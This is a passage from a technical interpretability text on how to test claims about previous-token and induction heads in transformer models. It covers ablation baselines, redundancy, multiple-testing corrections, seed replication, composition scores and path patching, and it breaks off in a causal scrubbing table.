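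A test in the post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also preserves the head's usual strength. It uses a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, in which head 0 of the first layer mostly attends to the previous token but sometimes attends to the current token or the start token. The researchers took this head's attention weights from an unrelated text. They used the real text's value vector at the previous token and the unrelated text's value vectors everywhere else, so the head could pass on information from the real text only if it came from the previous token.

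The loss here covers predictions for which copying from an earlier repetition is especially useful. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised it from 0.160 to 0.213. When the induction heads' keys depended on the real text only through the previous-token part of head 0, the model recovered 79% of that difference. The test also cut the keys off from the other first-layer heads and from the token's own embedding, so the missing 21% can't measure how much head 0 relies on attending to other positions, and the result doesn't contradict Scherlis's 99%.

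According to the post, keeping the head's whole output would have been a weaker test, because a high share would have shown only that the induction heads rely on head 0, not that head 0 reads from the previous token.

### Fixed patterns that are not fixed offsets

Replacing a head's pattern with its average over many texts removes all dependence on content but allows any positional pattern, including a sink or an even spread. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this to the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors for each of six tasks. Scores fell by 8% on average when every head's pattern was constant, and hardly fell when half of the heads' patterns were.

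These small drops look less impressive next to another of their results. Hassid and colleagues also tried setting every attention weight to zero, which leaves each token's vector with no information from other tokens. For the smaller RoBERTa model, this gives a baseline for the share recovered:

| Task | Original | Average patterns | Same decay with distance in every head | All zeros | Share recovered by average patterns |
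|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |

On the inference task, average patterns lowered the score only from 0.78 to 0.69, but they recovered just a quarter of what attention contributes. They did best on named entities and parts of speech, where neighbouring words are informative. This is consistent with the shape of the patterns. About 90% had a diagonal, meaning that tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours. Performance fell more on predicting hidden words, the models' original training task, where making all patterns constant raised the loss by 1 to 1.5 from around 2.

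#### Freezing heads during training

Li and colleagues, whose variance score for attention patterns came up earlier, applied a similar idea to models that predict the next token. Halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model, they measured each head's patterns on 32 texts. They then froze the patterns of the 36 heads that varied least, a quarter of the total. The value and output weights of these heads continued to train. Each frozen pattern has the form

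$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\bigl(\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)\bigr)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp\bigl(\alpha(l) + \rho(i-l)\bigr)} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

where $\alpha$ is a preference for absolute positions and $\rho$ a preference for distances. If $\rho(1)$ is far above every other value, the result is a previous-token head. If $\alpha(1)$ dominates, it is a sink. If $\rho$ falls slowly, it is a head that favours recent tokens. The procedure rejects a head if the fitted pattern differs too much from the head's average pattern. It doesn't compare the fit with individual texts, so a head can pass even if its attention on any one text depends on content.

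Freezing a quarter of the heads raised the final perplexity by only 0.77%, averaged over three training runs, but the model had 2,500 further updates in which to adapt. In one run, perplexity rose by 5.1% immediately after freezing and ended 0.67% above normal. Freezing the heads after training, with no chance for the model to adapt, raised perplexity by 8.2%. The figures without adaptation are more relevant to what a trained head does.

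Further training also hid most of the differences between frozen patterns. Li and colleagues tried five kinds, including one with randomly drawn preferences for positions and distances. With a quarter of the heads frozen, all five raised final perplexity by between 0.66% and 0.78%. These small increases are therefore weak evidence about the patterns the heads had learned. An experiment without further training gives better evidence that some heads can work without content-based routing. In Qwen3-4B, freezing a tenth of the heads lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 percentage points over five tasks.

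The frozen heads in the 124-million-parameter model were mostly not previous-token heads. Li and colleagues measured each head's spread of attention by its normalised entropy, which is 0 for a head that attends to a single token, as a perfect previous-token head does, and 1 for an even spread. The frozen heads averaged 0.837, compared with 0.678 for other heads with the same distribution over layers. At position 3,000, these values correspond to even attention over roughly 810 and 230 tokens. The frozen heads were not sinks either, as they gave the first token only 0.023% of their attention.

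A variance score can make a diffuse head look stable even when its attention depends on content. A frozen pattern that works well is therefore evidence for a fixed offset only if the pattern has a narrow peak at that offset.

#### Heads that the model can do without

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They scored each program by adding up the smaller of the predicted and actual weights in every cell, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. The best program scored 0.69 on average in GPT-2 small. If the program's rows also sum to 1, that corresponds to about 82% of attention going to the same places. An exact shift would score only 0.43 on this measure against head A, which gives 0.6 of its attention to the previous token.

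Hayes and colleagues then put the programs' patterns into the models, starting with the heads that matched best, and compared the damage with that from zero-ablating the same heads. In GPT-2 small and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the programs did less damage at every level tested. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the two interventions were indistinguishable until roughly a quarter of the heads had been changed. The researchers conclude that these first heads were largely attention sinks that contribute little the model depends on. Replacing such a head with a program does no measurable harm, but neither does zeroing it, so the result is no evidence that the program describes anything the model uses.

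Programs from the wrong category did far more damage, raising perplexity by over 1,000% once they had replaced 5% to 10% of the heads. Value vectors are a likely reason. A head that attends to a sink writes very little, but if a wrong pattern directs it to ordinary tokens, it may write large vectors of a kind that later layers did not receive in training.

### Why removing one head may change little

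If removing a head barely changes the loss, other heads may be providing the same information. Suppose two heads both supply the previous token. Removing either one raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.01, which makes each look dispensable, but removing both raises it to 3.20.

The exact-shift test has the same problem, because the share for either head would be calculated by dividing by only 0.01. Removing one head permanently and testing the other avoids this. The loss then starts at 3.01 and rises to 3.20 when the second head is also removed. An exact shift that gives 3.04 therefore recovers 84% of the 0.19 difference, which is large enough to measure.

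Xu measured this kind of redundancy in a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Four heads in the first layer attend to the code word, and Xu zeroed them separately and together:

| Heads removed from the first layer | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
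| Four other heads | 84.7% |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% |

The separate drops add up to 36.6 percentage points, but removing the four heads together causes a drop of 69.2. Evidently, when only one head is removed, the others compensate for much of its absence. Ordinary prediction loss hardly distinguishes these heads from the four control heads. Removing the four heads raised it from 1.706 to 1.823, and removing the controls raised it to 1.802.

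Some heads compensate only after other heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, researchers identified backup name-mover heads, which take over copying a name when the heads that normally copy it are gone. An analyst can't find such a backup by looking for two heads that do the same thing in the intact model, but can ablate everything outside a proposed group of heads and check whether the behaviour survives. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of the study of those name-mover heads, which used mean ablation on everything outside the group. The study's criteria also required the group to include redundant components with a similar role.

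Previous-token heads probably compensate for one another too. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu zeroed three of them one at a time, and each removal lowered accuracy on an induction test by at most one percentage point from a baseline of 16.1%. Xu did not zero the model's strongest previous-token head (layer 6, head 9), so these results are weak evidence that induction can work without the previous token.

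### Removing previous-token heads as a group

Xu's main method allows for compensation by zeroing all the candidate heads at once. It calls for two comparisons. One removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, to show whether the choice of heads matters. The other removes every head in those layers, which gives an upper bound on the damage. For previous-token heads, Xu removed those above the higher selectivity threshold and measured the effect on synthetic induction, where the model has to continue a repeated pair of random tokens:

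| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Induction nearly disappears in all three models, as expected if induction heads need information about the previous token. But the baselines are very low. OLMo 1B went from 20 correct answers out of 2,000 to none, and once accuracy reaches zero, it can't show whether removing one group of heads does more damage than removing another. In OLMoE 1B-7B, even removing random heads eliminates almost three quarters of the correct answers.

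A more serious problem is that the three values for the random comparison are identical to those Xu reports for the induction circuits, which have only three or four heads and lie mostly in other layers. Separate runs with eight or nine heads would almost certainly have given different numbers, so Xu appears to have reused the earlier results. A proper control matters because most of the previous-token heads are in the first few layers, where removing heads can damage the computation in later layers. In the 51-million-parameter model, zeroing the whole first layer raised the ordinary loss from 1.71 to 3.96. Xu gives no upper bound for the previous-token groups and no ordinary loss after their removal, so general damage could explain part of the collapse.

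Even a collapse in a well-controlled experiment wouldn't confirm the offset, because zeroing a head deletes everything it writes, including whatever it copies when it attends to punctuation or the current token. Looking at where the loss rises can help. Wang and colleagues collected the contexts where the loss rose most when they removed each of two induction heads, and found that one of the heads was more involved with punctuation and special characters. If removing a supposed previous-token head mainly harms predictions after brackets, the head may matter for some reason other than its attention to the previous token.

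Replacing the patterns of all eight heads in Pythia 1B with fixed shifts would test the offset. If this restored accuracy from zero to about 4%, the heads' attention to other tokens would be unnecessary for this task. Grammar and split words couldn't produce the result, because the synthetic sequences consist mostly of unrelated tokens. The same test is weaker on natural text. If most split words had two pieces, replacing a subword joiner with a shift would also recover much of the loss from removing it. Measuring the share of loss recovered separately for words with more than two pieces would distinguish a subword joiner from a head that reads from a fixed offset.

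## Testing many heads and layers at once

Researchers usually find the heads they remove or replace by searching the whole model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a search for previous-token heads involves 144 tests, each of which could produce a false positive. Trying more offsets or training checkpoints adds more tests.

### How many heads pass by chance

If none of the 144 heads reads from a fixed offset and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 7 heads will pass on average (144 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{144}$, which is over 99.9%. A researcher who tries ten offsets on each head runs 1,440 tests and can expect about 72 false positives.

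The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

| Search | Tests | Expected false positives at 5% | Bonferroni threshold | Permutations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offset | 144 | 7.2 | 0.00035 | about 2,900 |
| Ten offsets | 1,440 | 72 | 0.000035 | about 28,800 |

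The last column applies to permutation tests, for example one that shuffles which earlier position counts as the previous token. $B$ permutations can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.00035 requires about 2,900 of them. With that many, a head passes only if no permuted score reaches its real one. With ten times as many, a head could pass even if up to nine permuted scores did. The same limit applies to comparisons with random networks, so no head could pass a Bonferroni test over 144 heads with only 100 random networks.

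It often takes less compute to record only the highest score across all heads in each permutation and compare every real score with these maxima. A few hundred permutations are then enough to set a 5% threshold that covers all the heads. If each permutation shuffles positions in the same way for every head, the maxima also reflect the dependence between heads.

The corrected significance thresholds are small, but meeting them takes only a few times as many texts. For a one-tailed $z$ test, the cut-off rises from 1.64 to 3.39 for 144 tests and to 3.98 for 1,440. Since $z$ grows with the square root of the number of texts, a head that would just pass an uncorrected test on 100 texts would need about 425 texts to pass with 144 tests and about 585 with 1,440.

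*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows what can happen without a correction. It tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer of a randomly initialised BERT correlate with sentiment, using the network's internal vectors for 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the p-values fall below 0.05, although the network has learned nothing. According to the paper, a correction should remove these results, but not effects that are large relative to chance yet no larger than in a random network. A correction also can't fix a wrong null model. With enough texts, the decay head from earlier would still pass the test against the even-spread null.

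### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of false positives among the results that pass. To keep it at or below 5% over $m$ tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give rank $k$ the threshold $0.05\,k/m$.
3. Find the last rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept that result and every result ranked before it.

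For ten invented heads, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | no |

The third head passes even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the fifth head's p-value is below its threshold, and all heads ranked before the fifth then pass too. With a Bonferroni correction, which sets a threshold of 0.005 for all ten heads, only the first two would pass. Without any correction, six would pass.

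Controlling the chance of any false positive is appropriate when a single mistake would have serious consequences, for instance when a paper's account of a circuit depends on one head. For a screen before ablation, it is better to control the proportion of false positives among the heads that pass. If 20 heads pass and one is a false positive, the researcher wastes one ablation, whereas a Bonferroni threshold might have excluded several real heads.

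The 5% limit on the expected share of false positives applies to the whole list, and the share in one part of the list can be much higher. Suppose 60 results pass in the ten-offset search, 55 at offset 1 and five at offset 2. Up to three false positives are expected, and they could make up most of the offset-2 group. A researcher who wants to claim that offset-2 heads exist should run the procedure on the 144 tests for that offset alone.

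The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive dependence, but scores for different offsets in one head tend to be negatively related because each row of attention sums to 1. A stricter version of the procedure works under any dependence. It divides the 5% by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$, which is 5.55 for 144 tests and 7.85 for 1,440.

### Attention to ambiguous words in Pythia

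Rivière and Trott corrected for a much larger number of tests in their study of heads that attend from ambiguous words such as "lamb" to the word that settles their meaning. They subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token, then ran a one-tailed paired t-test for every head at every checkpoint, with a false-discovery correction across all the tests. Pythia 14M has 24 heads and 154 checkpoints, which gives 3,696 tests. Pythia 410M has 384 heads and was tested at 20 checkpoints, which gives 7,680. Without a correction, about 185 of the Pythia 14M tests and 384 of the Pythia 410M tests would pass by chance if no head had the preference being tested.

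In Pythia 14M, several heads survived, including heads 1 and 2 of layer 3 (the study numbers both layers and heads from 1). Only head 2 in that layer was still significant at the final checkpoint. In Pythia 410M, 11 heads survived. These heads attend to the disambiguating word more than their general attention to the previous token would predict.

That doesn't make them heads for word meaning. When the researchers inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 attended mainly to "of", as a previous-token head would. Head 1 kept attending to "friendly", even though it no longer passed the subtraction test at the end of training. Head 2 is most likely a previous-token head whose attention is somewhat sharper at these nouns than elsewhere. The correction makes it unlikely that this difference arose by chance, but the researchers needed the inserted words to tell which rule the head follows.

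Including every checkpoint also changes the threshold. If one head passes at 150 checkpoints, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold at rank 150 of 3,696 is about 0.002, compared with 0.000014 at rank 1. The 150 results come from nearly the same weights and amount to roughly one finding, yet they make it easier for every other head to pass. For a claim about the finished model, correcting over the 24 tests at the final checkpoint is better.

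### Why many heads are not many replications

Heads in one model share their training and test texts, so their scores can rise and fall together. This doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes the actual number much less predictable. If the 144 heads formed 12 groups of identical heads, the average would still be 7.2 false positives, but no head would pass in 54% of searches and at least 12 would pass in the rest. Finding 12 heads when about 7 are expected by chance would then be weak evidence that any of them reads from a fixed offset.

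Dependence between heads matters even more when a researcher uses heads as data points. In GPT-2 small, Li found a correlation of −0.21 between one measure of rotation in the QK weights and the previous-token score, after controlling for a simpler measure. If the 144 heads were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.36 to −0.05, which excludes zero. Li instead grouped heads by layer and got an interval from −0.51 to 0.08, which includes zero and is about as wide as one would expect from 40 independent heads.

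For claims about models in general, the unit has to be the model. Li's seven models separated perfectly by positional encoding, with the three RoPE models above the four others. Treating the 35 heads in that comparison, five per model, as independent gives a p-value of 0.000025, which Li reports as descriptive only. The formal test uses only the median for each model. There are

$$\binom{7}{3} = 35$$

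ways to choose which three models carry the RoPE label, and only one gives this separation, so the exact p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. Testing more heads per model can't lower it. With one more model of each kind and the same perfect separation, it would fall to 1/126, or 0.008.

Even 0.029 is probably a little too low. It counts separation in only one direction, and a two-sided test gives 2/35, or 0.057. Two of the RoPE models are Pythia models that share training data and much of their design. Counting them as one leaves 15 possible arrangements and a p-value of 0.067. The separation persisted when Li left out any one model or used the top one, three or ten heads, but these checks reuse the same seven models and add no replications.

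### Repeated training runs

Retraining the same architecture from another random seed gives a replication. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M. In every run, the model's highest score rose around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The location was less consistent. In Pythia 14M, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott found the same split for attention to disambiguating words.

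A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 2" identifies a head in only one trained model. A claim about the architecture should instead describe the head's function and perhaps a range of layers. Nine seeds also give limited support for such a claim. Even if all nine runs develop such a head, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of runs that do is only 72%.

Xu found larger differences in six seeds of the 51-million-parameter model that retrieves a code word. All six learned the task, but the candidate heads were all in the first layer in one seed and in the last few layers in the other five. Xu then removed the heads at the same four first-layer positions in another seed. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 25.1%, about as much as when Xu removed that seed's own candidates. Xu concludes that both seeds use these four heads. But the control removed heads only from the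 last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have had the same effect. The caption of the paper's summary figure also describes such cross-seed removals as having no effect, which contradicts this result.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all kinds of head across training runs. They trained 26 small architectures repeatedly, most of them 50 times. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, using the cosine similarity of the attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. When they allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, but heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

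These similarities need a baseline because even heads that do different things can overlap. The attention matrices of a perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token share their first two rows, so their cosine similarity is $2/T$ on a text of $T$ tokens. That is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and this overlap could explain part of the drop. Choosing the best of several candidates raises the scores further. An average of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of heads reappear.

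### Selection and confirmation on separate texts

Chance can substantially inflate the highest of 144 scores. Suppose all 144 heads give the previous token 0.30 of their attention on average, and each measured mean has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest measured mean will be about 0.38 on average. On new texts, the expected mean for that same head is still 0.30.

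Besides removing this bias, confirmation on separate texts reduces the number of tests:

1. Divide the texts into two sets, with all extracts from one document in the same set.
2. On the first set, try any heads, offsets, scores and thresholds, and choose a short list.
3. Write down the heads on it, the offset for each, the score, the treatment of the first token and the threshold.
4. Test only those heads on the second set, and correct for the length of the list.

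With 12 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold in the last step is 0.0042, which requires about 240 permutations. Correcting for the full search would require 28,800. The smaller correction is no longer valid if the researcher changes the offset or threshold after seeing the confirmation texts, because those texts then become part of the search.

Xu set the induction threshold by removing heads in Pythia 410M, then applied it to three larger models. Removing the heads it identified in those models produced between 94% and 100% of the maximum loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that the threshold transfers. The evidence for the heads themselves is weaker, because Xu selected them and measured the effect of removing them on the same 2,000 synthetic sequences. Xu also tested OLMoE 1B-7B on natural text, where removing the four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing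 random heads from the same layers. Xu reports no comparable check for the previous-token threshold of 100.

### Where previous-token heads lie

Correcting over all heads at once supports claims about the model as a whole, such as roughly how many previous-token heads it has, but gives weaker evidence about any particular layer. Suppose 40 of 144 heads pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The threshold at that rank is 0.0139, so a layer with 12 heads and no real previous-token head still has an expected 0.17 false positives. Eight such layers would have an expected 1.3 in total, so previous-token heads would appear to occur in more layers than they do.

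If the researcher chooses one layer in advance, there are only 12 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0042. Repeating this for all 12 layers gives an expected 0.6 false positives, and correcting for the number of layers brings the threshold back to 0.00035. Separate tests also cannot show that one layer has more of these heads than another. If the best p-value is 0.003 in layer 3 and 0.006 in layer 9, only layer 3 passes the 0.0042 threshold, even though the two results are nearly the same. To show that these heads are concentrated in one layer, the researcher has to compare the layers directly.

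Trott pooled every head in all 36 models and compared attention across layers. Average attention to the previous token fell significantly with depth, by about 0.11 from the start of a model to its end. The strongest heads can still be in later layers, as in Pythia 14M, where they are in layers 3 and 4 of 6. Dividing attention to the previous token by attention to the current one changed Trott's results on location but not those on timing.

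Xu reports that previous-token heads concentrate in the first four layers of the three 1B-class models. Of the 12 heads listed as the strongest, seven are in those layers, compared with three if they were spread evenly over 16 layers. The single strongest head in each model shows no such tendency:

| Model | Layer of the strongest head, counting from 0 | Last layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
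| 124M model | 6 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 11 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 410M | 5 | 23 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |
| OLMo 1B | 11 | 15 | 0.73 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 15 | 0.53 |

The three Pythia models have their strongest head about a fifth to a quarter of the way through, and the other three have it past the middle. This looks like a family trait, but the idea came from looking at the table, so it needs to be tested on other models. The seeds of Pythia 14M don't fit the pattern, because their strongest heads are in layers 3 and 4 of 6, at relative depths of 0.4 and 0.6. The pattern might still hold for larger Pythia models, which researchers could test with the other seeds of the 160M and 410M versions.

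## Linking heads across layers into a circuit

This kind of search can find previous-token heads and induction heads in the same model. To claim that two of them form a circuit, a researcher also needs evidence that the later head uses the earlier head's output.

### How offsets add

Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the previous token and 0.3 to the current one, and a head in the next layer does the same. Information can take four routes through the pair:

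| Offset in the first head | Offset in the second head | Total offset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Two routes have a total offset of 1, so the pair's shares at offsets 2, 1 and 0 are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09. Multiplying the two attention patterns as matrices performs the same sum for all positions at once:

$$(A^{(2)}A^{(1)})_{ij} = \sum_{l} A^{(2)}_{il}\, A^{(1)}_{lj}$$

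Chaining imperfect heads quickly spreads the combined attention across offsets. A third head of the same kind would leave 0.343 at offset 3 and 0.441 at offset 2, so the largest share would no longer be at the full distance.

Average shares combine this way only if each head behaves the same at every position. Suppose two heads, like head B, read from the previous token at the same 60% of positions and from the first token elsewhere. Multiplying their average shares gives 0.36 at offset 2, but the true share is close to 0.6 if those positions form long runs and can be as low as 0.2 if they are spread out. Multiplying the full patterns for each text and then averaging the diagonals is safer.

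Even a sharp diagonal in the product doesn't establish that information travelled along it. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Xu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *KV shifting attention enhances language modeling*, write out its effect for two adjacent layers, ignoring residual connections and feed-forward layers. With $W_{OV}$ for $W_O W_V$, it is

$$h_i = \sum_{j} (A^{(2)}A^{(1)})_{ij}\; W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_j$$

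What passes through both heads depends on the attention product and the product of their OV matrices. If the second head's value weights map the directions in which the first head writes to zero, the OV product is zero and the second head passes on nothing the first head wrote. In GPT-2 small, a head writes into a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream and reads its values from another 64-dimensional subspace. If those subspaces were randomly oriented, the second head would read on average only 64/768, or about 8%, of the squared length of the first head's output.

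The attention product can also put its weight on the wrong token. In the induction example, the earlier head attends from "Lovelace" to the first "Ada", and the later head attends from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace". The product therefore puts its weight on the first "Ada", but the induction head copies "Lovelace". The earlier head's output enters the later head's keys, so the information about "Ada" only helps determine where the induction head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. Q-composition works through the queries and V-composition through the values. The attention product describes only V-composition.

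### Combining the evidence for each link

The usual induction claim is that an earlier head copies each token's identity to the next position, a later head attends where a stored identity matches the current token, and the later head gets that stored identity from the earlier one. This claim is false if any of its three parts is false, so the method for combining their p-values matters.

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of $k$ p-values:

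$$\Psi = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

If every null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent, $\Psi$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the method to detect whether someone has modified a language model that outsiders can only query. The method suits this purpose because a change in any one feature of the output is enough to show that the model has changed.

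For a circuit, the method can hide a missing link. Suppose the test that the earlier head reads from the previous token gives $p = 0.001$, and the test that the later head uses its output gives $p = 0.60$. Then $\Psi$ is 14.8 and the combined p-value is

$$p_1 p_2\,(1 - \ln p_1 p_2) \approx 0.005$$

Fisher's null hypothesis is that both links are absent, so rejecting it supports only the claim that at least one is present. The first test had already established that, and the second link, which the circuit also requires, still has no support.

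The largest-p rule takes the highest p-value as the result for the whole claim, here 0.60. Its null hypothesis is that at least one link is absent. If link $m$ is the absent one, the rule can give a false positive at the 5% level only when $p_m$ is at or below 0.05, which happens at most 5% of the time:

$$P(\max_i p_i \le 0.05) \;\le\; P(p_m \le 0.05) \;\le\; 0.05$$

This argument doesn't require independent tests, which is useful because researchers often test all the links on the same texts. However, requiring every test to succeed lowers power. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real link, all three succeed only 51% of the time. The rule also doesn't correct for searching through many pairs of heads. A researcher who tries all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small has to correct for that many claims.

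Olsson and colleagues used a score that similarly depends on both heads. They calculated how strongly a later head's weights match a token with the same token copied by an earlier head, then scaled the result by how closely the earlier head resembles an ideal previous-token head. Strong matching therefore can't produce a high score if the earlier head doesn't attend to the previous token.

### Whether the weights connect

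A composition score measures how well the directions that an earlier head writes in line up with those that a later head reads. For K-composition, Wang and colleagues give the formula

$$\frac{\|M\,W_{OV}\|_F}{\|M\|_F\,\|W_{OV}\|_F}$$

where $M = W_Q^T W_K$ belongs to the later head and $W_{OV}$ to the earlier one. The maximum is 1. Randomly oriented matrices in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so even a score of 0.1 would be nearly three times the chance level.

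Li ranked all earlier heads by this kind of overlap for three induction heads in each of two models. In GPT-2 small, layer 4, head 11 came first every time, among 60, 60 and 72 earlier heads. In Pythia 410M, layer 5, head 2 came first among 128, 160 and 176. If the GPT-2 rankings were random and independent, layer 4, head 11 would come first all three times with probability 1 in 259,200. They aren't fully independent, because a head that writes in commonly read directions could rank first for many later heads. Checking how layer 4, head 11 ranks for later heads that don't perform induction would be a useful control.

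*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives a less clear-cut ranking for GPT-2 small. It found previous-token heads among the inputs to induction heads in 98% of cases, but at a median rank of 4, behind duplicate-token heads at 2. Including layer 0 moved duplicate-token heads up further, but the same pattern appeared on counterfactual prompts, so their higher ranks were not evidence of a task-specific connection.

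*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during training in a two-layer model. In later stages, scores fell between the heads that became induction heads and the first-layer heads that did not become previous-token heads. This drop is better evidence of a selective connection between previous-token heads and induction heads than a high final score alone would be.

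*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) measures the overlap between the subspace a first-layer head writes to and the subspace a second-layer head reads from. Its score is the cosine between the two best-aligned directions, though using an average similarity gave similar results. This score needs a baseline, because two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream would have a cosine of about 0.55. The study also checks what the connection does by passing token vectors through the first head's OV weights and the second head's QK weights. In an induction circuit, each token should get its highest score from a copy of itself.

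A good match in the weights doesn't prove that the model uses the connection, since the aligned directions may carry little information on real text. Some models can also perform induction without a previous-token head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how this works through Q-composition. At the second "Ada", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "Ada" and writes that token's position into the residual stream. A later head uses that position as its query and attends to the token one place after it. Because the later head performs the shift itself, finding induction in a model doesn't establish that the model has a previous-token head.

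### Changing what the earlier head delivers

Removing head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small would test whether induction depends on it. Rerouting the head's attention would test a more specific prediction, that the model will copy a different word.

One prompt contains "ninja turtle" and ends with another "ninja". The model predicts "turtle" next with 99% probability. The edit changes the attention pattern so that the head delivers "ninja" to the position of "pirate", another word in the prompt, instead of to "turtle". An induction head that relies on this output should then copy "pirate". With this edit and the head's output doubled, the model predicts "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%.

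General damage to the model would be unlikely to favour this particular word, so the result is good evidence that later heads use what layer 4, head 11 writes. However, the result comes from a single prompt, and the edit made little difference unless the head's output was also doubled, possibly because the earlier, less precise previous-token heads continued to supply the correct word. Useful controls would be to double the output without changing the pattern and to make the same edit to another head.

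### Path patching

Path patching tests whether information has to take a particular route. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) rewrite the model's computation so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. The routes that are important under the hypothesis receive the real text, and all the others receive unrelated text. If the hypothesis is correct, the loss on each token stays the same.

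The measure is again relative to a baseline:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } |L_{\text{hypothesis}} - L_{\text{original}}|}{\text{average } |L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}|}$$

In the baseline, every route through the induction heads receives the unrelated text.

They applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads. In the simplest account, the induction heads get their queries and values directly from token embeddings and their keys from the previous-token head. These three claims explained 49%, 64% and 53% of the effect when tested separately, but only 28% when tested together.

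Several first-layer heads partly attend to the current token, so the induction heads may also read a transformed copy of that token. Including these copies, and restricting the keys' first-layer input to the token before the one that the induction head copies, raised the total to 49%. Allowing queries and keys to use the last few tokens raised it to 55%, which suggests that the model matches more than one token. Finally, one induction head also copies tokens simply because they are likely to recur, and including the routes for this behaviour raised the total to 73.5%.

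A high share means that the named routes are sufficient, but other routes may have the same effect. Suppose an output depends on a majority vote among five identical heads. A hypothesis that names any three of them fully explains the output, even though the other two have the same role. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that the share can be too high if the unrelated text makes the baseline's predictions extremely bad, because even a poor hypothesis then looks good by comparison.

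### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is more general. It replaces an internal value with one from another text whenever a hypothesis says that the replacement shouldn't matter. The earlier test that kept only the previous-token part of a head's output was part of a larger analysis, which tested the queries, keys and values of a small model's induction heads. The results are shares of the loss recovered, and the last column multiplies the three separate results:

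| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
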